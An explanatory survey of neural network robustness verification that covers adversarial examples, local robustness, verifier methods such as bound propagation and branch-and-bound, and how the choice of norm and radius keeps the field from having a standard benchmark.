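# Norm, radius and test set: why neural network robustness verification has no standard benchmark

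## What a robustness verification problem consists of

Neural network robustness verification tries to prove mathematically that a neural network keeps its answer when its input changes slightly. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) collects 39 published approaches. Comparing verifiers requires a common set of test problems, and anyone who assembles one has to decide how to measure the size of a change, how large a change to allow, and which inputs and networks to use. Papers decide these things differently, which raises the question of whether the field can have a standard benchmark.

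### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and usually passes them through an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). A ReLU unit is "on" when its input z is positive, and outputs z unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output. For an image from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, the input is 784 pixel values and there are ten outputs, one per digit.

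Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered correctly classified photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, and the image-recognition network AlexNet then labeled every altered picture in their demonstration an ostrich. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

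Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then showed how easily a network can be fooled. Their method raises or lowers every pixel's value by the same small amount, choosing whichever direction increases the network's error. A step of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, changed a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

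Searching for adversarial examples is therefore one way to test a network, but a failed search proves little. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) retrained a network on adversarial examples found by one search algorithm. The retrained network looked more robust than the original when measured with that algorithm, but not when measured with a more accurate one. Verification instead aims to prove that no adversarial example exists within stated limits.

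### Local robustness

The property that most verifiers try to prove is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same correct answer for every input within a stated distance of x. In the notation of Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, with the symbols slightly changed:

for every x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x)

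Here fᵢ is the score for class i, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change from x to x′. The subscript p specifies which norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The radius ε is the largest change that the network has to withstand. The formula only requires the answer to stay the same, so f must also meet a separate condition, that it classifies x correctly. Otherwise, a network that gave the same wrong answer for x and every allowed x′ would count as robust.

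A verifier cannot try every x′. If each of 784 pixels may stay the same, rise by one brightness level or fall by one, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images to check. The mathematical statement of the problem treats pixels as real numbers, which makes the number of images infinite.

The property is called "local" because it concerns one input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft at five arbitrary points, using the ℓ∞ norm. At one point, the verifier, also named Reluplex, proved robustness at radii of 0.01 and 0.025 and found violations at 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. At three of the other points, it proved robustness at all five radii. So even for one small network, robustness depended on the input and the radius. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version of the property, which covers all inputs at once, but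 could prove it only for small networks.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

Most verifiers try to show that the network's margin stays positive everywhere in the region around x. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Any input in the region with a negative margin is a counterexample, because the network misclassifies it. The minimum margin over the region is hard to find exactly, so verifiers compute a lower bound on it instead. If that bound is positive, the network is proven robust in the region.

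A toy network from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, shows what can go wrong and how to repair it. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and its output is

y = −max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(−x₁ − x₂, 0)

The task is to prove that y is always greater than −5. The crudest method propagates intervals through the network. Each sum lies between −4 and 4, so each ReLU unit outputs at most 4, and y is at least −8. That bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is greater than −5. It allows for both units outputting 4 at once, which is impossible because one unit's input is the negative of the other's.

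Linear bound propagation keeps track of that dependence by bounding each ReLU above and below with straight lines. The two units have inputs z = x₁ + x₂ and −z, both between −4 and 4. On that range max(z, 0) is at most z/2 + 2, so the units output at most z/2 + 2 and −z/2 + 2. These bounds sum to 4, so y is at least −4 and the property holds.

On larger networks the straight lines are often too loose as well. The slack comes from unstable neurons, the ReLU units that are on for some inputs in the region and off for others, and it accumulates from layer to layer. Verifiers then use branch-and-bound, splitting the problem and computing a new bound for each part. They split it either by cutting the input region into pieces or by treating a unit's on and off states as separate cases. Parts with a positive bound are finished, and the verifier keeps splitting the others until none remain or it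 finds a counterexample. In the toy network one split is enough, because whichever unit is on, the other is off, and y is at least −4 in both cases.

The number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. Much of the progress has come from better bounds and from hardware. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's yearly competition in 2026, can process tens of thousands of sub-regions at once on a graphics processor.

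### What the answers mean

A verifier can return "proven", a counterexample, or "unknown", which includes running out of time. Anyone can check a counterexample by feeding it to the network, but there is no such shortcut for checking a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when tools disagree, the organizers therefore require the tool that claims a violation to produce a valid counterexample. An "unknown" result means only that the verifier did not reach an answer within its time limit, so the network may or may not be robust.

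A verifier is sound if it reports a property as proven only when the property holds, and complete if it settles every problem correctly given enough time and memory. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because a loose bound leaves true properties unproven. Branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each one, can make the method complete, and it stays sound as long as the bound for each part is sound, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out. In practice, complete and incomplete verifiers differ less than these definitions suggest, since a complete verifier with a five-minute limit also returns "unknown" on hard problems.

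Soundness is also limited in practice because most methods are based on exact real arithmetic, while computers round. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark by Manino and colleagues that targets rounding errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

### Instances, benchmarks and two measures

A single verification problem, called an instance, consists of a network, an input region, a required output and a time limit. For local robustness, an input, a norm and a radius define the region. A benchmark is a set of related instances. Ladner and colleagues give the example of one MNIST classifier with 100 images, each with a time limit and possibly a different radius.

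The most common summary of results on such a set is verified accuracy (also called certified accuracy), the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated norm and radius. Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 images correctly, and a verifier proves 60 of these robust, finds counterexamples for 20 and times out on 15. Verified accuracy is 60%. The true share of robust images is between 60% and 75%, and a better verifier could narrow this range without changing the network.

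Another measure does away with the fixed radius. The critical radius is the largest radius at which a network is still robust at a given input. Bastani and colleagues call it pointwise robustness and define it from the other side, as the point where robustness begins to fail:

ρ(f, x) = inf{ε ≥ 0 : f is not robust at x within radius ε}

("inf" stands for the greatest lower bound of the set.) *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists "exact bound radius" and "minimum adversarial distortion" as names for this quantity, and other papers use "robustness radius". A complete verifier can approximate it by binary search over the radius. Katz and colleagues placed it between 0.025 and 0.05 at one of the aircraft network's points. An incomplete verifier gives an underestimate, and a successful attack gives an overestimate because the adversarial example it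 finds may not be the nearest.

An adversary can make an input fail at radius ε exactly when the input's critical radius is at most ε. Plotting the share of such inputs against ε gives a robustness curve. Verified accuracy measures the same behavior at a single radius, as determined by one verifier.

### Comparing networks and comparing verifiers

Researchers use benchmarks in this field to compare how robust networks are, or to compare how much verifiers can prove and how fast. These two purposes are easy to confuse.

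Le and Cao compared ten MNIST classifiers that they trained identically except for the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They ran the same verifier, α,β-CROWN, on the first 100 test images for each network. At a radius of 0.007 in the ℓ∞ norm, average verified accuracy was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The public leaderboard of *RobustBench* (2020) also compares networks, but it uses attacks instead of a verifier and reports the share of inputs that survive them, which is an upper bound on robustness.

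In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) compared verifiers by keeping the networks and properties fixed and changing the proof method. The technique they added, which tightens bounds during branch-and-bound, cut the number of subproblems by as much as 96% on some instances.

Both kinds of study report verified accuracy, which can rise because either the network or the verifier has improved. Certified training also makes a network easier to prove robust, usually at a radius fixed in advance, so a higher score may reflect a more robust network, one that is easier to verify, or both. Readers cannot tell where an improvement came from unless the study holds either the network or the verifier fixed.

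Comparing networks and comparing verifiers also call for different instances. To compare networks, a benchmark should test them all at the same radius, and that radius should be meaningful, for instance small enough that no change of that size alters what the picture shows. To compare verifiers, it mainly needs instances that are neither trivial nor too hard to solve. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the OVAL21 benchmark, which uses binary search to set a separate radius for each pair of image and network, so that every instance is challenging. This suits a contest between verifiers but would be a poor way to rank networks, because a more robust network would tend to receive larger radii.

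### The argument against a standard benchmark

These definitions supply the starting point for an argument that the field cannot have a standard benchmark:

1. A verification result has meaning only relative to a norm, a radius and a set of inputs and networks.
2. No agreed reason picks out one such setting as the right one.
3. Rankings change when the setting changes.

Therefore there is no standard benchmark, and results from different papers cannot be compared.

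Premise 1 follows from the definition of local robustness. Meng and colleagues likewise write that robustness "only makes sense if the scope of perturbation is clearly defined" and the original input is properly specified. Premise 2 concerns justification. Katz and colleagues expected different inputs to have different robustness, and concluded that acceptable thresholds would have to be set for each input individually. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and a new radius could change the ranking of the networks, the verifiers, or both.

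Others in the field have complained about the situation this conclusion describes. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) observed that the community did not yet use commonly agreed evaluation protocols. Researchers often created benchmarks solely to evaluate their own method, and they claimed state-of-the-art performance for several methods without comparing them directly. The conclusion claims both that there is no official standard and that papers' results are not comparable. The second claim does not follow from the first, because papers could still produce comparable results without a standard if they happened to share enough instances.

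## The norm: how the size of a change to an input is measured

Two papers can share instances only if they measure changes to an input in the same norm. The norm determines which altered images a verifier must check, so proofs in different norms may cover very different images.

### Four measures of a change

Most papers use one of four measures. For a change z = x′ − x with d coordinates:

- ℓ0 counts the coordinates that change.
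- ℓ1 adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, |z₁| + … + |z_d|.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, √(z₁² + … + z_d²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, the maximum of |zᵢ|.

ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double the number of input values changed, but researchers usually call it one. They also call the set of all inputs within distance ε of x a "ball", whatever its shape.

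Which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure. Suppose one change to an MNIST digit turns a single black pixel white, and another alters the brightness of all 784 pixels by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels by 0.2 | 784 | 156.8 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

The white dot is the smaller change by the first three measures and the larger one by ℓ∞. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses a similar dot to show where ℓ∞ is a poor measure. An ℓ∞ ball needs a radius of 1 to include the dot, and at that radius it also includes all-black and all-white images, which no longer show a digit. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1 also includes the dot, but lets only a few pixels change by much.

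At the small radii that papers normally use, ℓ∞ allows a faint change to the whole picture. ℓ0 allows drastic changes to a few pixels, and Meng and colleagues consider it useful for changes confined to one region of an image. ℓ1 and ℓ2 limit the total change, which an adversary can concentrate in a few pixels or spread thinly over all of them.

### Converting a result from one norm to another

The sizes of a change in different norms constrain each other. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give the following chain:

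‖z‖∞ ≤ ‖z‖₂ ≤ ‖z‖₁ ≤ √d ‖z‖₂ ≤ d ‖z‖∞

None of these inequalities can be tightened, because for each one some change makes the two sides equal. The left part of the chain means that a proof of robustness in ℓ∞ at radius ε also covers ℓ2 and ℓ1 at the same radius. In the other direction, a proof in ℓ2 at radius ε covers ℓ∞ only at radius ε/√d.

For images this factor is large. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 coordinates, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets every color value move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. At a corner of this ball every coordinate has moved by the full amount, so the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 proof would need a radius that large to cover the whole ball.

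The largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of about 2.3/255. The smallest ℓ∞ ball that contains it has a radius of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture into uniform gray. No classifier can be robust at that ℓ∞ radius on images of two different classes, because the same gray image is within that distance of both. The inequalities always hold, but they rarely turn a published result in one norm into a useful result in another.

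### How a ranking can flip

Rankings can depend on the norm even for linear classifiers. A linear classifier with two classes computes a score w·x + b and chooses a class by the sign. A change z to the input alters the score by w·z. By Hölder's inequality, a change of ℓp size ε can lower the score by up to ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of ℓp, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The distance from an input to the decision boundary is therefore the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights.

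Suppose classifier A has weights (3, 4) and gives an input a score of 12. The input's distance to the boundary is 12/5 = 2.4 in ℓ2 and 12/7 ≈ 1.71 in ℓ∞. Classifier B has weights (5, 0) and gives the input a score of 11, so the distance is 11/5 = 2.2 in both norms. A is therefore more robust in ℓ2, and B is more robust in ℓ∞. The ranking changes because ℓ∞ lets an adversary move both coordinates by the full radius at once, which hurts A but not B, since B ignores the second coordinate. Only A would pass a benchmark at an ℓ2 radius of 2.3, and only B would pass one at an ℓ∞ radius of 2.

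Göpfert and colleagues proved that for any single linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the robustness curve. The flip can still occur because the amount of stretching depends on the classifier's weights. Distances for A are 1.4 times as large in ℓ2 as in ℓ∞, while distances for B are the same in both norms.

When the decision boundary is curved, the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues took a classifier that divides the plane along the parabola x₂ = x₁² and placed a set of points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The ℓ2 robustness curve jumps from zero to one at that radius, whereas the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves climb in several steps. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are equal where the parabola is level, but the ℓ∞ distance is shorter where it slopes, by a factor of up to √2. For another set of points around the same parabola, the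 three robustness curves almost coincided, so the effect depends on the data as well as the classifier.

Results for real networks are similar but less clear. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a verifier called MaxLin and reported the largest radius it could prove, averaged over ten test images. On MNIST, a five-layer convolutional network had a larger average ℓ∞ radius than a small LeNet-type network (0.027 against 0.021), but a smaller ℓ2 radius (0.100 against 0.118). An older verifier, CNN-Cert, produced the same reversal. With a third, Ti-Lin, LeNet had the larger radius in both norms, though only slightly in ℓ∞. All three verifiers compute lower bounds on the critical radius, so the reversal may come from the bounds and not from the networks.

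By contrast, the order of the three verifiers was the same in every norm. MaxLin proved the largest average radius and CNN-Cert the smallest for every network in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The size of MaxLin's lead over CNN-Cert did vary with the norm. It was 111% in ℓ∞ and 87% in ℓ1 on the five-layer MNIST network, but 36% in ℓ∞ and 59% in ℓ1 on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. The consistent order is not very surprising, since Xiao and colleagues ran the three methods in the same framework and varied only the bounds on one type of layer.

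### Why verifiers prefer boxes

Most verification work uses the ℓ∞ norm, mainly because an ℓ∞ ball is a box, in which each coordinate can take any value from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε regardless of the others. Interval bounds represent a box exactly, as Albarghouthi explains, and solvers that work with linear constraints need only two inequalities per coordinate to describe one. New verifiers still start this way. For example, *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig et al., 2026) defines robustness over an ℓ∞ ball and then rewrites the ball as a box for its solver.

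An ℓ2 ball is round, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly. Adding sides to a polygon brings it closer to a circle, but each side adds a constraint and slows the verifier. The ℓ1 ball has flat faces. Interval bounds cannot describe it, but linear constraints can, using one extra variable per coordinate.

Boxes also work well with the straight lines that verifiers use to bound ReLU units. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof by Salman and colleagues that these lines are essentially the best possible when the input region is a box and the verifier bounds each neuron separately.

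Meng and colleagues attribute the popularity of ℓ∞ to the attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the step size ε is an ℓ∞ radius. Software also made ℓ∞ easier to use than ℓ2. According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-LIB, the format used for problems in the yearly competition, did not support nonlinear operations, such as the squares in an ℓ2 constraint, until version 2.0 in 2026.

None of these reasons concerns the disturbances a network will meet in use. Convenience could still justify settling on ℓ∞ for comparing verifiers, provided that methods that do well on boxes also do well on other shapes.

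### Verifying in other norms

For a method based on linear bounds, accepting another norm takes very little work. Such a method ends with a linear function a·x + c that lies below the network's margin everywhere in the region. The minimum of that function over an ℓp ball of radius ε around x₀ is

a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖_q

which is the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers again. Both Xiao and colleagues and *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on neural feedback systems, rely on this step. Support still varies from tool to tool. Xiao and colleagues report that CNN-Cert handles ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, while DeepPoly, a widely used method, handles only ℓ∞.

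A tool that accepts ℓ2 may still handle it poorly, because the formula helps only at the input. To bound a ReLU with straight lines, the verifier needs a range for that neuron's input, and the ranges of all the neurons form a box. Chiu and colleagues (2025) point out that the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. The straight lines have to hold at those corners even though no allowed input reaches them.

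Their two-dimensional example shows the loss. The function is

f(x) = −max(x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0)

and the region is the disc of radius 1 around the origin. The box around the disc runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. On that range max(x, 0) is at most x/2 + 1/2, so f(x) is at least −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1. The largest value of x₁ + x₂ on the disc is √2, which gives a lower bound of about −1.71. SDP-CROWN, the method that Chiu and colleagues propose, keeps the same slopes but requires the line to hold only on the disc. That raises the constant from −1 to about −0.71 and the bound to −1.41, which is the true minimum. With n neurons the constant can improve by a factor of up to √n.

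The "SDP" in the name stands for semidefinite programming, an older and slower way to avoid the box. A semidefinite relaxation adds a variable for the product of each pair of neuron values, so the solver can track how neurons vary together. An ℓ2 limit fits into this directly because it limits a sum of squares. But the number of pairs makes the problem large. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2023) calculate that an MNIST classifier with only 200 ReLU units already needs a matrix of about a million entries, close to the limit of general solvers.

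Chiu and Zhang replaced the full matrix with a much smaller factorization and tested the method on an adversarially trained network under ℓ2 changes. Attacks failed on 77.4% of inputs, which is an upper limit on verified accuracy. Their method verified 76.2% of inputs, compared with 67.2% for α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2021 and 2022, and 20.9% for methods based on linear relaxations alone. SDP-CROWN extends the idea to larger networks by using semidefinite programming to derive the linear bounds, which adds one parameter per layer.

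*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since compared several methods in ℓ2. The table gives verified accuracy in percent for five of its fourteen networks. "Attack limit" is the share of inputs that survived an attack. BICCOS is one of the methods built into α,β-CROWN. The "Lipschitz product" is a very simple baseline that multiplies together the maximum factors by which each layer can magnify a change, and it takes about a second or less.

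| Network and ℓ2 radius | Attack limit | Lipschitz product | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 (regularized) | 50.5 | 29 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 49.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 (regularized) | 84 | 77 | 0 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 (regularized) | 72.5 | 47.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| MNIST CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 98 | 0 | 30.5 | 42 | 86.5 |
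| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5 | 0 | 13.5 | 9 | 49 |

On the large MNIST network under the ℓ2 norm, BICCOS proved no instances within its limit of 150 seconds each, while the baseline, a one-second multiplication, proved 77%. BICCOS is part of α,β-CROWN, a repeated competition winner. The table contains only ℓ2 results, so the contrast with ℓ∞ rests on α,β-CROWN's results on other networks. Even so, it is hard to maintain that a ranking of methods in ℓ∞ predicts their ranking in ℓ2.

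The results depend on the networks as much as on the norm, however. The first three networks are "regularized", meaning that they were trained to limit how much they magnify changes, and this favors both the Lipschitz product and SDP-CROWN. The Lipschitz product proved nothing on any of the study's five unregularized networks, and SDP-CROWN fell behind BICCOS on the unregularized CNN-A-Adv. Chiu and colleagues (2026) explain that SDP-CROWN loses precision because it encloses the possible neuron values in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. A layer's weights generally tilt the ellipsoid, and re-enclosing it in an aligned one adds slack. Their new version keeps the tilted shape and improved on every earlier method in the table, though they still call tight and scalable ℓ2 verification "a significant open challenge".

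The radii in the table also show that a radius can mislead when it is given without its norm. An ℓ2 radius of 32/255 is numerically four times the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 mentioned earlier, but spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each color value by about 0.6 of a brightness step, compared with up to 8 steps under the ℓ∞ radius.

Changes to a few pixels pose a different problem, because there are so many ways to choose the pixels. For any one choice, the allowed images form a box, since the chosen pixels can take any value and the others stay fixed. But an MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million triples, and a verifier that checked one box per choice would soon run out of time. A single box covering every choice would not help either, because it would contain every possible image. A practical ℓ0 verifier therefore has to check many choices of pixels together.

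### Rotation, lighting and text

All of these norms compare images number by number, which is not how people see. Göpfert and colleagues note that researchers often use ℓp norms as a substitute for the distance a person would perceive. But whether a person notices a change depends on the picture. A faint speckle stands out more against a clear sky than against gravel. No norm can capture this difference, because a norm is calculated from the change alone.

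ℓp norms describe many ordinary disturbances even less well. Moving a white digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which is close to the largest possible ℓ∞ change, yet the picture still shows the same digit. Albarghouthi notes that ℓp norms don't capture rotation and make little sense for text or source code.

There are two replies. The first, from Göpfert and colleagues, is that small ℓp changes are often invisible, so ℓp robustness is a reasonable lower bound on robustness as people would judge it. This works as a minimum requirement, because a network that an invisible change can fool is not robust in any sense a user would accept. But passing an ℓp test is only weak evidence of robustness to rotation, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one norm over another, since small enough balls in all of them contain only invisible changes.

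The other reply is that many disturbances become box problems when described by their own parameters. Lighting is the easiest case. Suppose every pixel of an image x changes in brightness by the same amount t, between −0.2 and 0.2. An extra linear layer in front of the network can turn t into the altered image. The verifier then checks a network whose only input is t, over an interval, which is a one-dimensional box. The resulting set of images is far smaller than the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2, where every pixel varies independently, so a network may well withstand the change in lighting and fail the ℓ∞ test.

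Rotation is harder because the new pixel values depend on sines and cosines of the angle and on interpolation between neighboring pixels, all of which the verifier has to bound. Some tools can do at least part of this. Ladner and colleagues list trigonometric functions among the operations that α,β-CROWN supports, and Xiao and colleagues report that the verifier 3DCertify handles both rotation and ℓ∞ perturbations.

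For text, Albarghouthi describes a box that covers replacing words with synonyms. In a simplified model, each word is one number. A sentence of 20 words with five options for each has about 95 trillion versions, too many to test individually. Instead, the verifier takes the interval from the smallest to the largest number among each word's synonyms. The resulting box contains every version, along with many points that don't correspond to any sentence. The box is tight if synonyms have similar numbers, but it can be arbitrarily loose otherwise.

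The box can therefore describe more kinds of change than the perception objection suggests, but not all of them. For changes that have no simple formula, such as a different expression on a face, researchers vary the short list of numbers that a generative network turns into an image. Chiu and colleagues (2025) report that such work commonly measures this variation in ℓ2, so the methods that handle boxes best are again at a disadvantage. The radius also refers to the internal coordinates of one generator, so two papers that use the same norm and radius with different generators verify different sets of images.

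## The radius: where the customary values come from and what could justify them

Two papers that use the same norm may still allow changes of very different sizes. Customary ℓ∞ radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, all for pixel values between 0 and 1. In the brightness steps of an 8-bit image, the CIFAR-10 radii are 2, 4 and 8 steps, while the MNIST radii are 25.5 and 76.5.

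### Where the customary values come from

Goodfellow and colleagues explained their MNIST radius of 0.25 in a footnote. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, because each one roughly records ink or no ink. Changes of up to 0.25 leave a clear gap between the two, and people can still read the digits easily.

Later papers settled on other values. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested networks at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and eight brightness steps on CIFAR-10. They used a ball to capture how similar two images look, but did not explain why it should have these radii. They also published the networks and invited other researchers to attack them, which probably helped spread these values.

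The value 0.3 turned out to be close to the limit of the Madry defense's training method. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), retraining the MNIST network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0 failed for every value above 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) puts the limit at about 0.35 and proposes a different initialization to make training work at larger radii. This limit may partly explain why 0.3 lasted, but it does not show how large a perturbation a network ought to withstand.

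Early work on proofs already used the smaller MNIST value. At about the same time, Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained MNIST networks with guarantees at 0.1. The shared radius let Wong and Kolter compare the results directly. Their network had a proven error of at most 5.8%, against 35% for the other. They also used 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), 0.05 for smartphone recordings of human activity, and 0.01 for photographs of house numbers. Their main text gives no reason for any of these values.

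Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, then reported CIFAR-10 results at both 2/255 and 8/255. They took both values from earlier work, describing 8/255 as the amount that empirical work typically considered and comparing their results at 2/255 with an earlier one by Dvijotham and colleagues. At 2/255, their best single network had a proven error of at most 46.1%. At 8/255 the bound was 78.2%, and the network misclassified 71.3% of unaltered images. MNIST showed the same gap, with bounds of 3.7% at 0.1 and 43.1% at 0.3. Each data set thus had a larger radius that researchers used with attacks and a smaller one at which proofs gave useful results.

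Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list 4/255 as a third customary value for CIFAR-10 without tracing it to a particular paper. They also examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness in general, not just verification, from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at only one radius, although the ranking of networks can reverse at another. Five used at least two radii, and five covered a wide range. Three of the last five studied randomized smoothing, a method that adds random noise to the input and yields a separate radius for each image.

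Risse and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had given reasons for the customary values. The footnote in which Goodfellow and colleagues defend 0.25 does not contradict this, because 0.25 is not one of the customary values.

### Radii in recent verification papers

Recent verification papers often use radii much smaller than 0.3 on MNIST. Le and Cao's 2026 comparison of ten identically trained classifiers used 0.007. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, used 0.03 and 0.05 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10 to match the yearly verification competition. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured an ℓ∞ distance of 0.33 between the two closest MNIST test images and remarked that the radius is typically much smaller than that, which implies that 0.3 is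 no longer typical.

The likely reason is that these papers often verify ordinary networks, which were not trained to be easy to verify. Wong and Kolter's method could prove nothing at 0.1 for an MNIST network with standard training. For the digits this network classified correctly, the provable distance to the decision boundary was only around 0.007, and training at 0.1 raised it to about 0.1. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, ran an established verifier on an ordinary five-layer MNIST network and proved 75.5% of the test images robust at 0.01 but only 0.5% at 0.03, so a study of such networks at 0.3 would prove no images robust.

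### The same number, different regions

Even when two papers report the same radius, they may have verified different sets of images. The most serious cause is scaling. Many networks take standardized inputs, which means that the software subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 2/255 in the pixels becomes 8/255 in the standardized values:

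(2/255) / 0.25 = 8/255

A paper that reports a radius of 8/255 in standardized units has tested changes of only two brightness steps. For CIFAR-10, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives standard deviations of 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010 for the three colors, and dividing by these would turn 2/255 into about 10/255. Because the three numbers differ, a radius in standardized units also allows slightly different changes to red, green and blue. The 2019 paper avoids both problems by making standardization the first layer of the network, so its radii refer to the original pixels.

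Older results can be hard to convert to the original pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. That radius would correspond to about 0.04 in the original images, or ten brightness steps, if the preprocessing only rescaled the pixels. With any other preprocessing, it would have no single equivalent in the original images.

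Rounding matters less. Writing 8/255 (0.03137…) as 0.031 shrinks the radius by about 1.2%, which makes little difference to a verifier that treats pixels as real numbers. But stored 8-bit images change in steps of 1/255, and 0.031 is only 7.9 steps, so a pixel can move by at most seven steps instead of eight. Some of the networks that Afzal and colleagues used have 0.0078 and 0.0313 in their file names. These look like 2/255 and 8/255 cut to four decimals, which makes them just short of two and eight steps. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses 0.032 for CIFAR-10, slightly more than eight steps. A proof at 0.032 also holds at 8/255 and 0.031, but a proof at 0.031 does not quite establish robustness at 8/255.

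Clipping the region to possible brightness values changes it more than rounding does. At a radius of 0.3, a black MNIST pixel can range from −0.3 to 0.3 without clipping, but only from 0 to 0.3 with it. Wong and Kolter define the region without clipping, whereas *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) keeps only the part of the ball in which every pixel lies between 0 and 1. Clipping is optional in CleverHans, a software library for generating adversarial examples, according to its *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

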